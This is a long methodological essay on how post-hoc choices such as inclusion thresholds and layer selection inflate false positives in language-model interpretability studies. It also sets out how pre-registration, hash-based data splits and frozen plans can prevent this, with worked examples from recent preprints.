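Even when the difference is real, selecting for significance makes it look larger. In the example with 80 facts, a measured difference must exceed 2.6 points to be significant. If the true difference is 1.5 points, every significant result in the right direction overstates it by at least 75%. Such results average about 3.4 points, more than twice the true difference. With 40 facts, the threshold for significance rises to 3.7 points.

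Ulrich and Miller note that reporting only significant studies tends to inflate estimates in this way, especially for small effects, and that later researchers may then overestimate the power of their replications. If another team accepts the 3.4-point estimate and wants an 80% chance of confirming the difference, it will calculate that it needs about 99 facts. If the true difference is 1.5 points, it needs about 500, and with 99 it has only a 24% chance of confirming that the difference exists.

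Picking the layer with the largest estimated difference inflates the estimate, even when no significance test is involved. If the true difference is 3.0 points at each of five layers, with independent errors and a standard error of 1.34, the largest of the five estimates averages 4.6 points. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but it doesn't disappear. A researcher can avoid it by choosing the layer on one set of facts and estimating the difference at that layer on another.

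### Why a single test can have the same problem

The researcher in the example ran two tests, but forking paths can cause the same problem with only one. Suppose she plots the average traces under both thresholds and sees that text and speech separate more clearly at 60%. She then thinks of a sensible argument for 60%, runs one test, and reports it.

If she judges clarity by the size of the gap relative to the error bars, she has in effect picked the threshold with the larger z. Her single test will be significant whenever a test at either threshold would have been. If there is no true difference, that happens 8.3% of the time, the same rate as if she had run both tests and reported the better one.

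If she had been certain to use 60% whatever the plot looked like, the false-positive rate would be 5%, even though the data, the test and the p-value could be the same in both cases.

### Rubin's objection

Rubin argues that researchers can avoid this problem by changing what the p-value refers to. In his example, a researcher adjusts for an additional variable (a covariate) because it correlates with the outcome in her sample. If the p-value covers all the analyses she might have run, she needs a correction. But she can also condition on the analysis she did run. The p-value then refers to imaginary replications that always include the covariate, so it doesn't matter what she would have done with other data.

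The argument is appealing because it seems odd for the evidence in a dataset to depend on a researcher's unspoken plans, and people don't usually discount a measurement because the scientist might have used another instrument. By Rubin's reasoning, the researcher could say that her p-value is for a study that always uses a 60% threshold.

One can test this by asking how often her analysis at 60% would be significant if there were no true difference, given her reason for running it. These are the rates for 40 and 80 facts:

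| Why she analysed the facts at 60% | Chance that this analysis is significant |
| --- | --- |
| Too few facts passed at 80%, and she had traced none of them | 5% |
| The gap looked clearer at 60% than at 80% | 8.3% |
| The test at 80% was not significant | 3.5% |

Rubin's argument works for the first reason, because the number of qualifying facts gives no information about the effect. It fails for the second because the test's error rate is 8.3%, not 5%, among the datasets that lead her to choose 60%.

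The third figure is low because, if the first 40 facts don't show a significant difference, all 80 together are less likely to show one by chance. But this researcher would have published the analysis at 80% if it had been significant, so whenever she stops there, the result is significant. Across both outcomes, her error rate is 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 3.5% = 8.3%. Most of these false positives come from the analysis at 80%, which the third figure leaves out.

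Bi, Markovic and colleagues (2017), in *Inferactive data analysis*, explain what valid conditioning requires. Suppose an analyst computes some quantity $Q$ from her data $T$, sees the value $q$, and chooses her test statistic $s$ accordingly. She now knows that her data belong to the datasets for which $Q = q$, so she has to compare her result with those datasets rather than with all possible ones:

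$$p = P_0\big(s(t) \geq s(T) \,\big|\, Q(t) = q\big)$$

$P_0$ is the probability under the null hypothesis, and $t$ is a dataset that might have occurred. For the researcher who chose the threshold with the clearer gap, the right comparison is with null datasets in which the gap also looked clearer at 60%. This raises her p-value from 0.037 to about 0.062.

They also discuss an example from Cox (1958), whose work Rubin cites in support. A statistician receives a measurement from one of two normal distributions with the same mean but different variances, and is told which one it came from. She can reasonably use the variance that applies to her measurement and ignore the other. But Bi and colleagues point out that she was given this information, whereas their analyst got hers by examining the data. Unlike knowing which distribution a measurement came from, seeing which threshold gives the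 clearer gap reveals whether the error happened to be large.

Rubin limits his position in two ways. He treats running analyses until one is significant as p-hacking, which he discusses separately from forking paths, and he accepts that a researcher needs a correction when she would take any of several tests as support for the same claim. Both apply to the constructed example, because the researcher could have said that text and speech differ under either threshold.

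As his imaginary replications suggest, she can remedy this by fixing the threshold at 60% now, before tracing a fresh set of facts. The new p-value will then mean what he says it does.

### Late choices in published work

A limited search found no interpretability paper that reports changing its fact-inclusion threshold after seeing the traces. This is weak evidence of how often it happens, since a methods section can look the same whether or not the researchers changed the threshold.

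*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), an interpretability paper, tests claims about models' explanations of themselves by intervening on the models' internal states. At the chosen strength, the intervention hardly ever changed the text a model wrote. For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, the effect was exactly zero in 1,126 of 1,164 cases. One deliberately large edit had already confirmed that the intervention could work, so the researchers could have increased the strength until effects appeared. The paper reports that they instead kept the strength unchanged after seeing these results, and treated the zeros as a limit of the measurement rather than as proof of no effect.

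*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that if researchers set a numerical threshold before the analysis and a claim misses it, they can't quietly replace the claim with a weaker one. The paper credits three of its most useful results to thresholds that made failures unmistakable.

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) is a clear example of labelling a late choice honestly, although it studies models' behaviour rather than their internals. Aggarwal asked twelve language models to predict unpredictable events, such as whether an asset's price would rise. The models made a prediction 37.6% of the time when they saw a panel of real market data, and 38.3% of the time when the panel's technical indicators came from the wrong date. Testing whether two rates are equivalent requires a margin, which is the largest difference that the researcher would count as negligible.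 Aggarwal used 5 percentage points. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.1 to +3.1 points, which is within that margin, so the rates counted as equivalent.

An appendix states that Aggarwal chose this margin after seeing the estimate, and that readers should treat it as a descriptive convention. With that information, a reader can try other margins:

| Comparison with the real panel | 90% interval, in points | Within ±5 | Within ±4 | Within ±3 |
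| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong-date indicators, all twelve models | −2.1 to +3.1 | yes | yes | no |
| Wrong-date indicators, only the seven models whose decisions varied | −3.6 to +5.4 | no | no | no |
| Entire panel fabricated, all twelve models | −4.5 to +2.7 | yes | no | no |

The second row also has a case-selection problem. The other five models gave the same decision on every item, so including them pulls the average difference towards zero and narrows the interval. Aggarwal reports this and warns against applying the pooled result to frontier models in general.

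However, the labelling is inconsistent. The main text calls the equivalence test "pre-specified", and a figure caption uses the same word for the margin. Someone who reads the figure but not the appendix will wrongly think the margin was set in advance, so a disclosure like this needs to appear next to the result it qualifies.

Aggarwal was more careful about changing a scoring rule. A model trained to decline unanswerable questions sometimes gave a probability of exactly 50% on questions it could answer, and the existing rule counted this as "no". Excluding these answers would have raised the model's accuracy on one set of 40 questions from 90% to 100%. Aggarwal kept the existing rule for the main result and reported the 100% figure as a secondary analysis, reasoning that it is an error to change a scoring rule after seeing the data.

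The researcher in the constructed example could do the same. Her main result would be the 3.0 points and p = 0.11 for the 40 facts that passed the 80% threshold. She would then add the 2.8 points at 60% and say that she lowered the threshold because the first test wasn't significant.

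## What does a pre-registration of case selection contain?

A pre-registration has to fix the fallback rule, the rest of the case selection, and the analysis. Clinical trial researchers have long registered their plans, and psychologists started doing so later. The practice is newer in machine learning, and the available templates are for other kinds of work, so researchers studying a model's internals have to add several items.

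### Templates from machine learning

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) adapts pre-registration to studies that train a model to predict an outcome. One of its examples shows how much a cut-off can matter. A model can predict with almost 100% accuracy whether a social media post will get at least 10 re-posts, because few posts do and "no" is nearly always the right answer. When researchers use the same data to predict the number of re-posts, the model explains only about 35% of the variance.

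One pre-registration form has two phases. In phase A, before any training, the researcher states the research question, the outcome, the input variables, how she will build and filter the data, the metric and the baselines. In phase B, after training and validation but before she opens the test data, she records the final model, whether she has already accessed them, and every change since phase A. She can revise her plan while developing the model, as long as she lists the revisions.

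Hofman and colleagues tried the form on six PhD students, who each had 90 minutes to predict teenage depression from survey answers. They had to remind several students to commit to a choice instead of listing options. One student had registered a plan to fill in missing values with the mean, later decided that the most common value would be better, but kept to the mean because of the plan. Three of the six said that if the test score was disappointing, they would change the model and go back to the test data, which would bias the score if they didn't report it.

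The exercise shows that people can fill in the form and still miss its purpose. It can't show that the form reduces errors, because there was no comparison group working without it. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about the paper she co-wrote, Jessica Hullman calls pre-registration an honor system. She also mentions a participant who realised that his earlier work on the behaviour of transformers (the architecture behind most language models) would have been hard to register because it was exploratory. Much of interpretability is also exploratory, and a researcher who doesn't yet have a specific claim to test has little to register.

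*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* lists 31 degrees of freedom in seven groups, from the choice of model to selective reporting. To illustrate them, it tests language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers give 2,430 versions of the experiment. The results ranged from below 0 to above 1 on a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. Some of this spread presumably reflects real differences between models or questions, but a researcher could still pick three models that agree and present them as a robustness check.

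The paper also argues that registration is useful even when an experiment takes seconds and costs almost nothing to repeat, because researchers can then more easily try many versions and report one. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, because the code contains only the version that the researcher kept. For a tracing study, the code would show a threshold of 3 out of 5 but not that the threshold had been 4 the week before.

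### What a study of a model's internals has to add

Much of the template for AI agents carries over, because a tracing study also begins by asking a model questions. The researcher still has to fix the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the decoding settings, the rules for retries and malformed answers, the main outcome and the statistical test. She can skip the items on memory, tools and the number of agents. These are the main items she has to add:

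| Item | What the plan has to fix |
| --- | --- |
| Inclusion rule | The scoring rule, the threshold and the modality rule |
| Site of intervention | The kind of state (hidden state, MLP or attention output), the layer and the token position |
| Corruption method | The size of the noise and the number of draws, or the prompt that supplies replacement activations |
| Effect measure | Probability or logit difference, and whether to normalise it |
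| Control | The comparison the effect has to beat, such as patching at a random position |
| Unit of analysis | Whether averages and standard errors count facts or prompts |

The inclusion rule is the easiest of these to overlook. The template includes a question about how the researcher will handle refusals and malformed answers, and its catalogue contains a warning against choosing items after the fact. But a tracing study usually excludes facts the model gets wrong, which a behavioural study would count as results. A tracing plan therefore has to define a correct answer precisely before it specifies the main outcome.

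### Splitting the items by hash

Some choices, such as the layer, are hard to make without looking at data. *What Would Falsify It?* handles this by making them on separate items. The study had 2,116 multiple-choice questions, and it assigned them to three groups using a hash, a function that turns any text into a string of characters that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Within each type of task, it ranked the questions by the hash of their identifiers and divided them into 202 for development, 298 for selection and 1,616 for testing. Nobody could then move an awkward question to another group without breaking the rule. (A plan should also name the hash function, since trying several would bring the choice back.)

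The development questions were used to build the method. An early version, which represented the information of interest as a single direction in the model's internal states, failed a basic check on these questions and was replaced before any intervention results existed. The selection questions were used for a trial run of the finished method. Each model was then analysed once on the test questions. The software enforced this limit by requiring an explicit command for each test run, blocking repeats of completed random seeds, and allowing no more runs after three seeds, which the plan counted together as one analysis. In one model, an effect that looked real on the selection questions disappeared on the test questions.

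The development questions also helped to set the sample size. The study needed 154 usable questions for its main model. Because 5 of the 40 development questions (12.5%) had been unusable, it needed 154 / (1 − 0.125) = 176 questions in total, which it rounded up to 200.

The study chose the layer where the relevant information was easiest to recover, regardless of where the intervention worked best. This prevents a circular result, but the paper acknowledges that it may favour a layer that stores the information over one that uses it. Choosing the layer where the intervention had the largest effect on the development items would also have avoided circularity, because the test used new items.

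The study had already measured how often each model changed its answer across all 2,116 test questions and used the counts to calculate statistical power, so the questions weren't completely unseen. This seems harmless, because those answers didn't reveal how the interventions would turn out.

### A model protocol for text and speech

The following is an invented plan for a study of whether factual recall differs between text and speech in a model that accepts both.

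| Item | What the plan fixes |
| --- | --- |
| Model | One checkpoint, identified by the hash of its weights file, with the numerical precision |
| Fact pool | 7,000 CounterFact facts, sorted by the hash of their identifiers: the first 1,000 for development, the other 6,000 for the test |
| Prompts | One wording and voice to select facts, another wording and voice to trace them, with all the prompts attached |
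| Answers per fact | 5 from text and 5 from speech, sampled at temperature 0.7, with no retries |
| Scoring rule | Correct if the answer names the object or a listed alias, and no other object of the same type |
| Threshold | At least 4 of 5 correct |
| Modality rule | The fact must pass in both modalities, and is traced in both |
| Exclusions, before tracing | Ambiguous subjects, objects that the model splits into several tokens, and recordings where the alignment software is less than 90% confident about the position of the subject |
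| Fallback | If fewer than 150 facts remain, use 3 of 5 in both modalities. If there are still fewer than 150, report an estimate without a test |
| Corruption | Noise on the subject with three times the standard deviation of the input vectors, averaged over 10 draws |
| Site | The hidden state at the subject's last token, at the layer with the largest average effect on the development facts, chosen separately for text and speech |
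| Primary measure | For each fact, the indirect effect with text minus the indirect effect with speech, averaged over facts |
| Smallest effect of interest | 3 percentage points |

The decision rule says what the researcher will conclude from each possible result:

- If the 95% confidence interval excludes zero, the effect of restoring this state differs between text and speech.
- If the 90% interval lies entirely between −3 and +3 points, any difference is too small to matter.
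- If both are true, there is a difference but it is smaller than 3 points.
- If neither is true, the study is inconclusive.

The smallest effect of interest needs a reason other than convenience. Here it is 3 points, about a third of the 8.7 points that restoring a single state recovered in GPT-2 XL. If the differences have a standard deviation of 12 points, as in the constructed example, 150 facts give a standard error of 0.98. The study has about an 86% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, and about an 84% chance of ruling out a difference that large if the true difference is zero.

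The plan should also limit what the researcher will conclude from a smaller effect in speech. A spoken subject is spread over more tokens than a written one, so restoring one state could have a smaller effect even if the model recalls the fact by the same mechanism. As a secondary measure, the researcher could report the share of the lost probability that each restoration recovers.

The fact pool is large because Modica and Landin listed only 70 facts that SpiritLM knew from speech, so a plan that required 150 facts from the Known dataset would probably have failed. If 30 of the 1,000 development facts pass, about 180 of the 6,000 test facts should pass too, but the number could easily be anywhere from 110 to 250. Thirty facts is also a small sample for choosing a layer. A bad choice of layer would make the study less likely to detect a difference, but it wouldn't produce false positives.

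The researcher can fill in this plan in two phases, as Hofman and colleagues suggest. She registers everything in the table before tracing any facts. After tracing the development facts, she adds the two layers and any changes, and only then traces the test facts.

### Why the fallback is not a late change

Let $N$ be the number of test facts that pass at 4 of 5. The plan leads to one test if $N$ is at least 150 and to a different one if it is smaller, so the chance of a false positive is

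$$P(N \ge 150)\,P(\text{significant} \mid N \ge 150) + P(N < 150)\,P(\text{significant} \mid N < 150)$$

Because the count carries no information about the effect, both conditional probabilities are 5%, and so is the total, however likely the fallback is. (If the study ends without a test because too few facts pass even at 3 of 5, the rate is slightly lower.)

Suppose 110 facts pass at 4 of 5 and 180 pass at 3 of 5. Under the plan, the researcher runs one test on the 180 facts, with a 5% false-positive rate. Tracing the 110 first, and adding the other 70 only if the result wasn't significant, would raise that rate to 7.9%.

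The error rate would stay at 5% even if she hadn't specified 150 in advance, as long as she hadn't traced any test facts. Writing the number down lets readers check that the count led to the change. She can make this check easier by publishing the list of selected facts before she starts tracing.

If she uses the fallback, she has to state the new estimand in the paper. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* allows staged plans of the same kind, such as lengthening the context by 500 tokens if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%.

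### How to freeze the plan

A plan is useful only if readers can tell that it came before the results. The common ways of freezing one differ in how well they establish this:

| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public registry, such as OSF or AsPredicted | A third party recorded this text on this date | Whether the researcher had already run the analysis |
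| Commit to a public code repository | The exact text, and its place in the project's history | The date, unless the host or an outside copy confirms it, because authors can set commit dates themselves |
| File hash | A copy released later is identical to the original | The date, unless someone else received the hash at the time |
| Software lock | The analysis ran under the committed plan, if the lock worked | The date, and whether anyone altered the lock |

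A registry can keep a plan private until the researcher chooses to release it, so registering early doesn't have to reveal the idea. Interpretability researchers often use code repositories instead. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, froze six plans and pushed each one to its repository before running the held-out test on the model concerned. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) released its plan together with the tag that marks the frozen version, so readers can check the order of events.

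*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) has a plan with a hash and a commit timed to the second, but the repository is private, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has independently confirmed the time. The type of hash also matters. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) used MD5, an old function that lets someone construct two different files with the same hash. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

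*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) used a software lock that let the experiment command run only if the plan matched the committed file byte for byte. This mainly protects researchers from accidentally departing from their own plan.

None of these methods shows that the researcher hadn't already seen the results. A psychologist who registers a plan before recruiting participants can't have seen their data, but anyone can download an open model and trace it before registering a plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the full procedure and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

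They tested this on two tasks that use a language model as a measuring instrument and have no real effect to find. In one, the models labelled peer reviews from 2020 as written by people or by AI. Of 7 setups that had produced a false effect on the previous model, 6 failed to do so on the first eligible model released after registration. Nobody seems to have tried this with inclusion thresholds for tracing. Its drawback is that a result about the next model doesn't answer a question about the current one, so it would suit a researcher who wants to make a claim about language models in general.

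### Pilots and amendments

A researcher can use a pilot, a small trial run, to help design the study, as long as she reports it and keeps its facts out of the main test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried, because someone who tested fifteen wordings may have kept the one that gave the expected pattern. A tracing plan should likewise list the thresholds and layers the researcher tried on the pilot facts.

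Even a careful plan can contain a mistake. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Patching the Protocol*, describe three repairs to their own registered studies, in which a language model proposed rules and a program checked them. In one, a trial run produced no acceptable proposals. The plan had set a budget of 50 for 20 workers who each needed at least 3, or 60 in total, so no proposal could pass. Without the trial run, they might have concluded that language models can't design such rules. A tracing study would run a similar risk if its scoring rule could never accept a spoken answer.

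In another study, the program crashed after producing 37 pairs of data. Chen and colleagues fixed it, kept the 37 pairs, and published a check that readers can rerun to confirm that the fault hadn't affected those pairs. They recommend such a check for every repair made after data collection begins. For instance, if alignment software failed partway through a tracing study, the researcher could run the repaired version on the earlier recordings and show that it finds the subject in the same places as before.

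They record repairs in an append-only log, where new entries never replace old ones. The log makes changes visible, but a logged change can still be biased. For example, they chose 100 by judgement when they corrected the impossible budget, and they acknowledge that their checklist doesn't cover such choices. Three repairs from one research programme are little evidence that the checklist works elsewhere.

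An amendment can apply to later experiments without changing the verdict on an earlier one. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of model merging, kept the full text of every version of its plan. After its first result, it added hypotheses and pass criteria for the next experiments but kept the first verdict, which it had reached under the original criteria.

### Registered Reports

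In a Registered Report, a journal sends the plan to reviewers and decides whether to accept the study before any results exist. A null result can then be published as easily as a positive one, which ordinary pre-registration doesn't guarantee. Reviewers can also criticise the case selection while the researchers can still change it. They might ask why 3 points is the smallest effect of interest, or notice that the fact pool is too small for speech.

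NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, hosted workshops with this format in 2020 and 2021 under the name "pre-registration". Hofman and colleagues consider the format harder to implement than their own form, because it needs qualified reviewers at the planning stage, while a simple registration needs only someone to time-stamp a document. Reviewers can't tell whether a researcher has already traced the model either, but if they ask for a different threshold or a new set of facts, any tuning she did in secret becomes less useful.

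## What have pre-registered interpretability studies reported?

Four single-author preprints from 2026 report studies in which the researcher fixed the plan before examining the model's internals. Only one includes a test of factual recall, and none uses speech or images.

Three of the four studies use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites a model's hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call each direction a feature, and a feature is active on an input if the SAE includes it in that input's sum. They hope each feature has one recognisable meaning, which a single neuron often lacks.

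### Verdicts fixed in advance

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, tested whether the geometry inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, is more curved along meaningful directions. Holonomy is a way to measure curvature. If someone carries an arrow around a closed loop on a flat table without turning it, it comes back pointing the same way. On a globe, an arrow carried from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around it, and back to the pole comes back rotated by 90 degrees. Richards traced small loops in two-dimensional planes through the space of hidden states, measuring distances by how strongly the next layer responds to a movement. The measure is the angle of rotation per unit of enclosed area:

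$$H = \frac{|\theta|}{A}$$

An "active" plane contained the directions of two features that were active on the input, and a "mixed" plane combined one active feature with an inactive one. Richards predicted more holonomy on active planes. Before inspecting the measurements, he fixed the design, the analysis and a materiality threshold, which is the smallest effect that would count. It was a 25% increase, or 0.223 on a logarithmic scale. The plan also said how each result would be read:

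| Verdict | Where the 95% confidence interval lies |
| --- | --- |
| Corroborated | Entirely above the threshold |
| Falsified | Entirely below the threshold |
| Inconclusive | On both sides of the threshold |
| Undefined | The data don't allow the comparison |

Across 390 inputs, active planes had about 26% less holonomy than mixed ones (interval 14% to 36% less), so the verdict on the first prediction was "falsified". The second prediction, that holonomy would rise with the size of the hidden state's component in the plane, got the same verdict (interval 20% less to 4% more). The third was that holonomy would rise from random to mixed to active planes. Richards left it undefined because the random planes had much smaller components than the others and he couldn't match them.

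"Falsified" therefore covers both a clear reversal and an effect that may be zero. The paper's subtitle calls the result a preregistered reversal, but the rule had no separate verdict for one. The interval excludes zero, which is good evidence that the difference runs opposite to the prediction. It is less certain that the reversal is large enough to matter. On a logarithmic scale, a 25% increase is the same size as a 20% decrease, and the interval includes smaller decreases.

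The prediction was also harder to corroborate than it looks, because a verdict of "corroborated" requires the entire interval to lie above 25%. Richards chose the sample size to detect a 25% increase with 90% power, which presumably means a 90% chance that the interval would exclude zero. With an interval as wide as the one he obtained, a true increase of exactly 25% would be judged "corroborated" only 2.5% of the time and inconclusive 95% of the time. For a 90% chance of "corroborated", the true increase would have to be about 59%. This doesn't weaken the verdict he reached, but an inconclusive result would have been uninformative, which is why a power calculation needs to use the same rule as the verdict.

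Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, also allows for inconclusive results. Merin investigates whether language models compute intermediate values that they never write, such as *a* + *b* in a word problem whose answer is *a* + *b* − *c*. An appendix lists about 70 analyses with their status and outcome. About 40 are pre-registered, and Merin labels the others as exploratory, descriptive, post hoc or pilots. The appendix also separates post hoc analyses for which Merin wrote a rule for interpreting the result before seeing it from those with no rule.

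One pre-registered study tested Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs the same layers up to four times. Its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 6.5% after one pass to 23% after four, a gain of 16.5 points. Some of this gain could come from the model having seen the published problems in training, so Merin repeated the test with new names and numbers in the problems. The plan required at least half of the original gain, or 8.25 points. The new gain was 6.4 points, with an interval from 3.4 to 10.0, and Merin labelled the result "unclear". That label seems right, since the interval includes both the threshold and gains well below it.

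Another test couldn't be scored because its sanity check failed. Merin trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from hidden states, to find an intermediate value at the last token of the prompt. As a check, the same kind of probe had to read a digit that appeared in the question. It was right 40.8% of the time, exactly the rate for always guessing the most common digit. A probe that can't read a digit from the question could also miss an intermediate value that is present.

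The failed check led to the paper's main finding. Merin wrote sets of ten prompts that differed only in that digit, and subtracted each set's average hidden state to remove everything the prompts shared. A probe could then read the digit 92% to 97% of the time, compared with 15% to 23% for a standard probe, so the hidden states had contained the digit before the subtraction. This study was exploratory, but Merin registered a replication on a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the new probe averaged 88% and the standard probe averaged at most 14%. In a larger Ouro model, the new probe averaged 79%, below the threshold of 80%, and Merin reported the result as "mixed".

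### Bars that moved and bars that could not fail

Merin lowered one threshold after seeing a result. Study 1 tested whether a probe could read *a* + *b* better than control combinations such as *a* − *b*, after allowing for what it could learn from copies of the individual numbers. The margin over the best control was 11.8 percentage points, short of the required 15. Merin then set a threshold of 2.5 points for Study 2, which had new problems and stricter controls. The margin in Study 2 was 7.5 points, which met the new threshold but would have missed the original one.

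Study 2 used new problems, so luck in Study 1 couldn't carry over as it could if a researcher lowered an inclusion threshold and retested the same facts. However, passing a bar of 2.5 supports a weaker claim than passing a bar of 15. Merin also changed the scoring between the studies, so the margins aren't directly comparable. With the old scoring and the new controls, the margin in Study 2 was 5.2 points. The appendix reports all of this in one row.

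*Polymorphism Is Rotation* has a stranger problem, in which the thresholds stayed put while the tests changed. The paper tries to explain every weight of a small transformer that tracks nested brackets, and asks whether independently trained models arrive at the same internal coordinates. It set four bars before the analysis:

| Bar | What it compares | Threshold | Result for the main model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
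| Behavioural | Outputs of the explanation and the model | Mean divergence below 0.0001 | Missed, at 1.74 times the threshold |
| Parametric | Weights of the explanation and the model | Largest mean squared error below 0.001 | Passed by construction |
| Causal | Predicted and measured effects of patching a component | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed by mathematical identity |
| Predictive | Predicted and measured losses after removing a component | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed by mathematical identity |

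The original plan was to predict the patching effects with attribution patching, which uses a single gradient. In five trained models, the correlation between predicted and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 and was negative in three. The paper replaced this method with integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along the path between two internal states. The threshold stayed at 0.99, but the test could no longer fail because, by a theorem, that sum equals the effect it is supposed to predict, apart from rounding.

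Something similar happened to the parametric bar. The plan was to write the explanation as a program and compile it into weights, but the compiler wasn't available. The explanation was instead the trained model itself, simplified and annotated, so its weights matched the model's because they were the same weights.

The paper states this and tells readers not to treat these passes as evidence about the mechanism. It directs them instead to comparisons between independently trained models, which could fail and did. The correlations were 0.52 to 0.69, well below the required 0.99. These failures led to the paper's main claim, that such models perform the same computation in coordinates that differ by a rotation. An SAE trained on one model reconstructs another's hidden states worse than a constant guess would, but it works almost as well as on its own model once the researcher undoes the rotation.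 Because the failed comparisons prompted this claim, they didn't test it. The better evidence is that it also held in nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model.

A numerical threshold therefore constrains the researcher only if the plan also fixes the quantity to be compared with it. In a causal tracing study, fixing "at least 4 of 5 correct" achieves little if the researcher can still change the scoring rule.

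### How the studies chose their cases

Merin's test of factual recall comes closest to the studies in the earlier sections. The prompt was "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", so the model had to work out the country without writing it. Merin first asked Qwen2.5-7B about 1,083 cities and kept the 1,038 for which it gave both the right country and the right capital. This excluded only about 4%, so the average over known facts can't differ much from the average over all of them. The two averages could differ much more for SpiritLM, which recalled only about a tenth of its facts from speech.

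Merin then replaced the part of the hidden state that represents the country with the corresponding part from a city in another country. At the last token of the city's name, this changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs, while a random replacement of the same size did so in none. At the last token of the prompt, the replacement never changed the answer, although a simple classifier identified the country there with 81% accuracy at the first of the three layers where Merin made the replacement and at least 92% at the other two. Merin chose the layers and positions in pilot experiments and does not mention using separate cities for them. Any overlap could matter for a small effect, but is unlikely to explain a difference between 79% and zero.

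Richards's passages had no right answers, so he could not select them by correctness. He took passages from Wikipedia articles in a seeded random order, cut each to its first 64 tokens, dropped any that were shorter, and used the first 390 that remained. He rejected planes only if their two directions were nearly parallel in the model's geometry, using a limit he had set on synthetic points. None of these rules depended on the holonomy values.

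Yet the result is hard to interpret, mainly because of how he selected cases. Each active plane used the *strongest* usable pair of active features, while the mixed plane's inactive partner was random. The two kinds of plane therefore differ in how strongly the model uses their directions and how many it uses, as well as in whatever "meaning" adds. In a check after the freeze, an overall measure of the carried frame's distortion explained about 40% of the variation in the gap between planes, while its stretching-and-shearing part explained only about 14%. Richards concludes that the design can't isolate meaning, and proposes comparing the strongest active pair with another active pair. Fixing the selection rule beforehand kept him from choosing it to produce the reversal, but didn't ensure that the comparison was the right one.

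*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines the selection of cases itself. Researchers often have one language model write an explanation of an SAE feature and another score it. In one version, the scorer reads a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether they fit the explanation. Neuronpedia, a public website for such features, cuts its positive examples to 17 tokens around the token where the feature is most active. In a random sample of 500 features, the most active token was the ninth in 91.3% of those examples.

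A rule that never reads the explanation can exploit this. Chen tested one that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. The average of its accuracies on positive and negative examples was 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the explanations. Chen registered this analysis, but the exact size of the gap depends on a reconstruction of the marks, which Neuronpedia doesn't store. If the marks in negative examples had been at random positions, the rule would have scored 88.0% and would not have won significantly more runs than the models. A rule that only counts the marks, wherever they are, scored 96.9%, so the flaw itself seems well established.

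Chen also registered a test of whether the flaw changes which features look well explained. Chen's criterion for harm was that the scores correlate more strongly with how the examples were cropped than with scores on uncropped text. The correlations were 0.51 with cropping and 0.73 with the uncropped scores, so the verdict was that harm to the ranking was "not shown". In later simulations, the test detected harm only once cropping made up about 60% of the simulated scores, so it could have missed a moderate distortion.

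### From 40 neurons to 400

Chen's other main comparison was between two models' predictions of when individual neurons in GPT-2 XL would be active. OpenAI had published GPT-4's predictions, which were based on written explanations, and Chen compared them with predictions from Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options. In a pilot on 40 neurons, the correlation with true activity was 0.025 higher for Jev than for GPT-4, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27). Chen then fixed the main test and the wording for each possible outcome before running the test on 400 neurons, including the original 40.

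Expanding the sample from 40 neurons to 400 resembles adding facts after a non-significant result. If Chen would have stopped at 40 had the difference been significant, the false-positive rate would be about 9.5%, because the pilot was a tenth of the full sample. To address this, Chen also reported the 360 new neurons separately. Jev did better than GPT-4 on 232 of them (p = 4.6 × 10⁻⁸). Across all 400, Jev averaged 0.197 and GPT-4 averaged 0.160.

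Other results were less favourable to Jev. It showed no advantage when Chen compared only the order of the predictions, and GPT-4 was slightly ahead when Jev used a coarser four-level scale. The plan had listed this second result in advance as an adverse outcome. A post hoc breakdown also showed that most of Jev's lead came from predicting which passages would activate a neuron, rather than which tokens within them. Someone who read only the main test would probably overestimate how broad Jev's advantage is.

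### Changes to the plans

All four plans changed or had problems. Richards revised his once, before collecting any experimental data, because he had calculated the sample size from measurements at the wrong point in the network. He corrected it using inputs reserved for pilots. The revised plan still called for a distance measure that requires an estimate of how 2,304 dimensions vary together, and 390 inputs are too few to provide one. This problem was foreseeable from those two numbers. The plan included a fallback, but Richards acknowledges that it measured the most important confound less well.

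In two of Merin's studies, the frozen code didn't match the written plan. One program required 90% accuracy where the plan required 50%, and Merin corrected it after the first run without changing the statistics. The other omitted a planned check. Merin calculated it afterwards from the saved data and got 0.098, just under the 0.10 at which the design would have failed. Researchers who write a plan as both text and code should state in it which version prevails.

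Chen adjusted a setting when a trial run of another model failed on 21 of 100 passages. The full run still lost 88 of 11,590, too few to matter much. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports only one deviation from its plan, a change to the training penalty. Under the original penalty, the model's error would have stayed about ten times too high to meet the behavioural threshold. But the paper also describes replacing the planned prediction method and the planned form of explanation, so there were at least three deviations.

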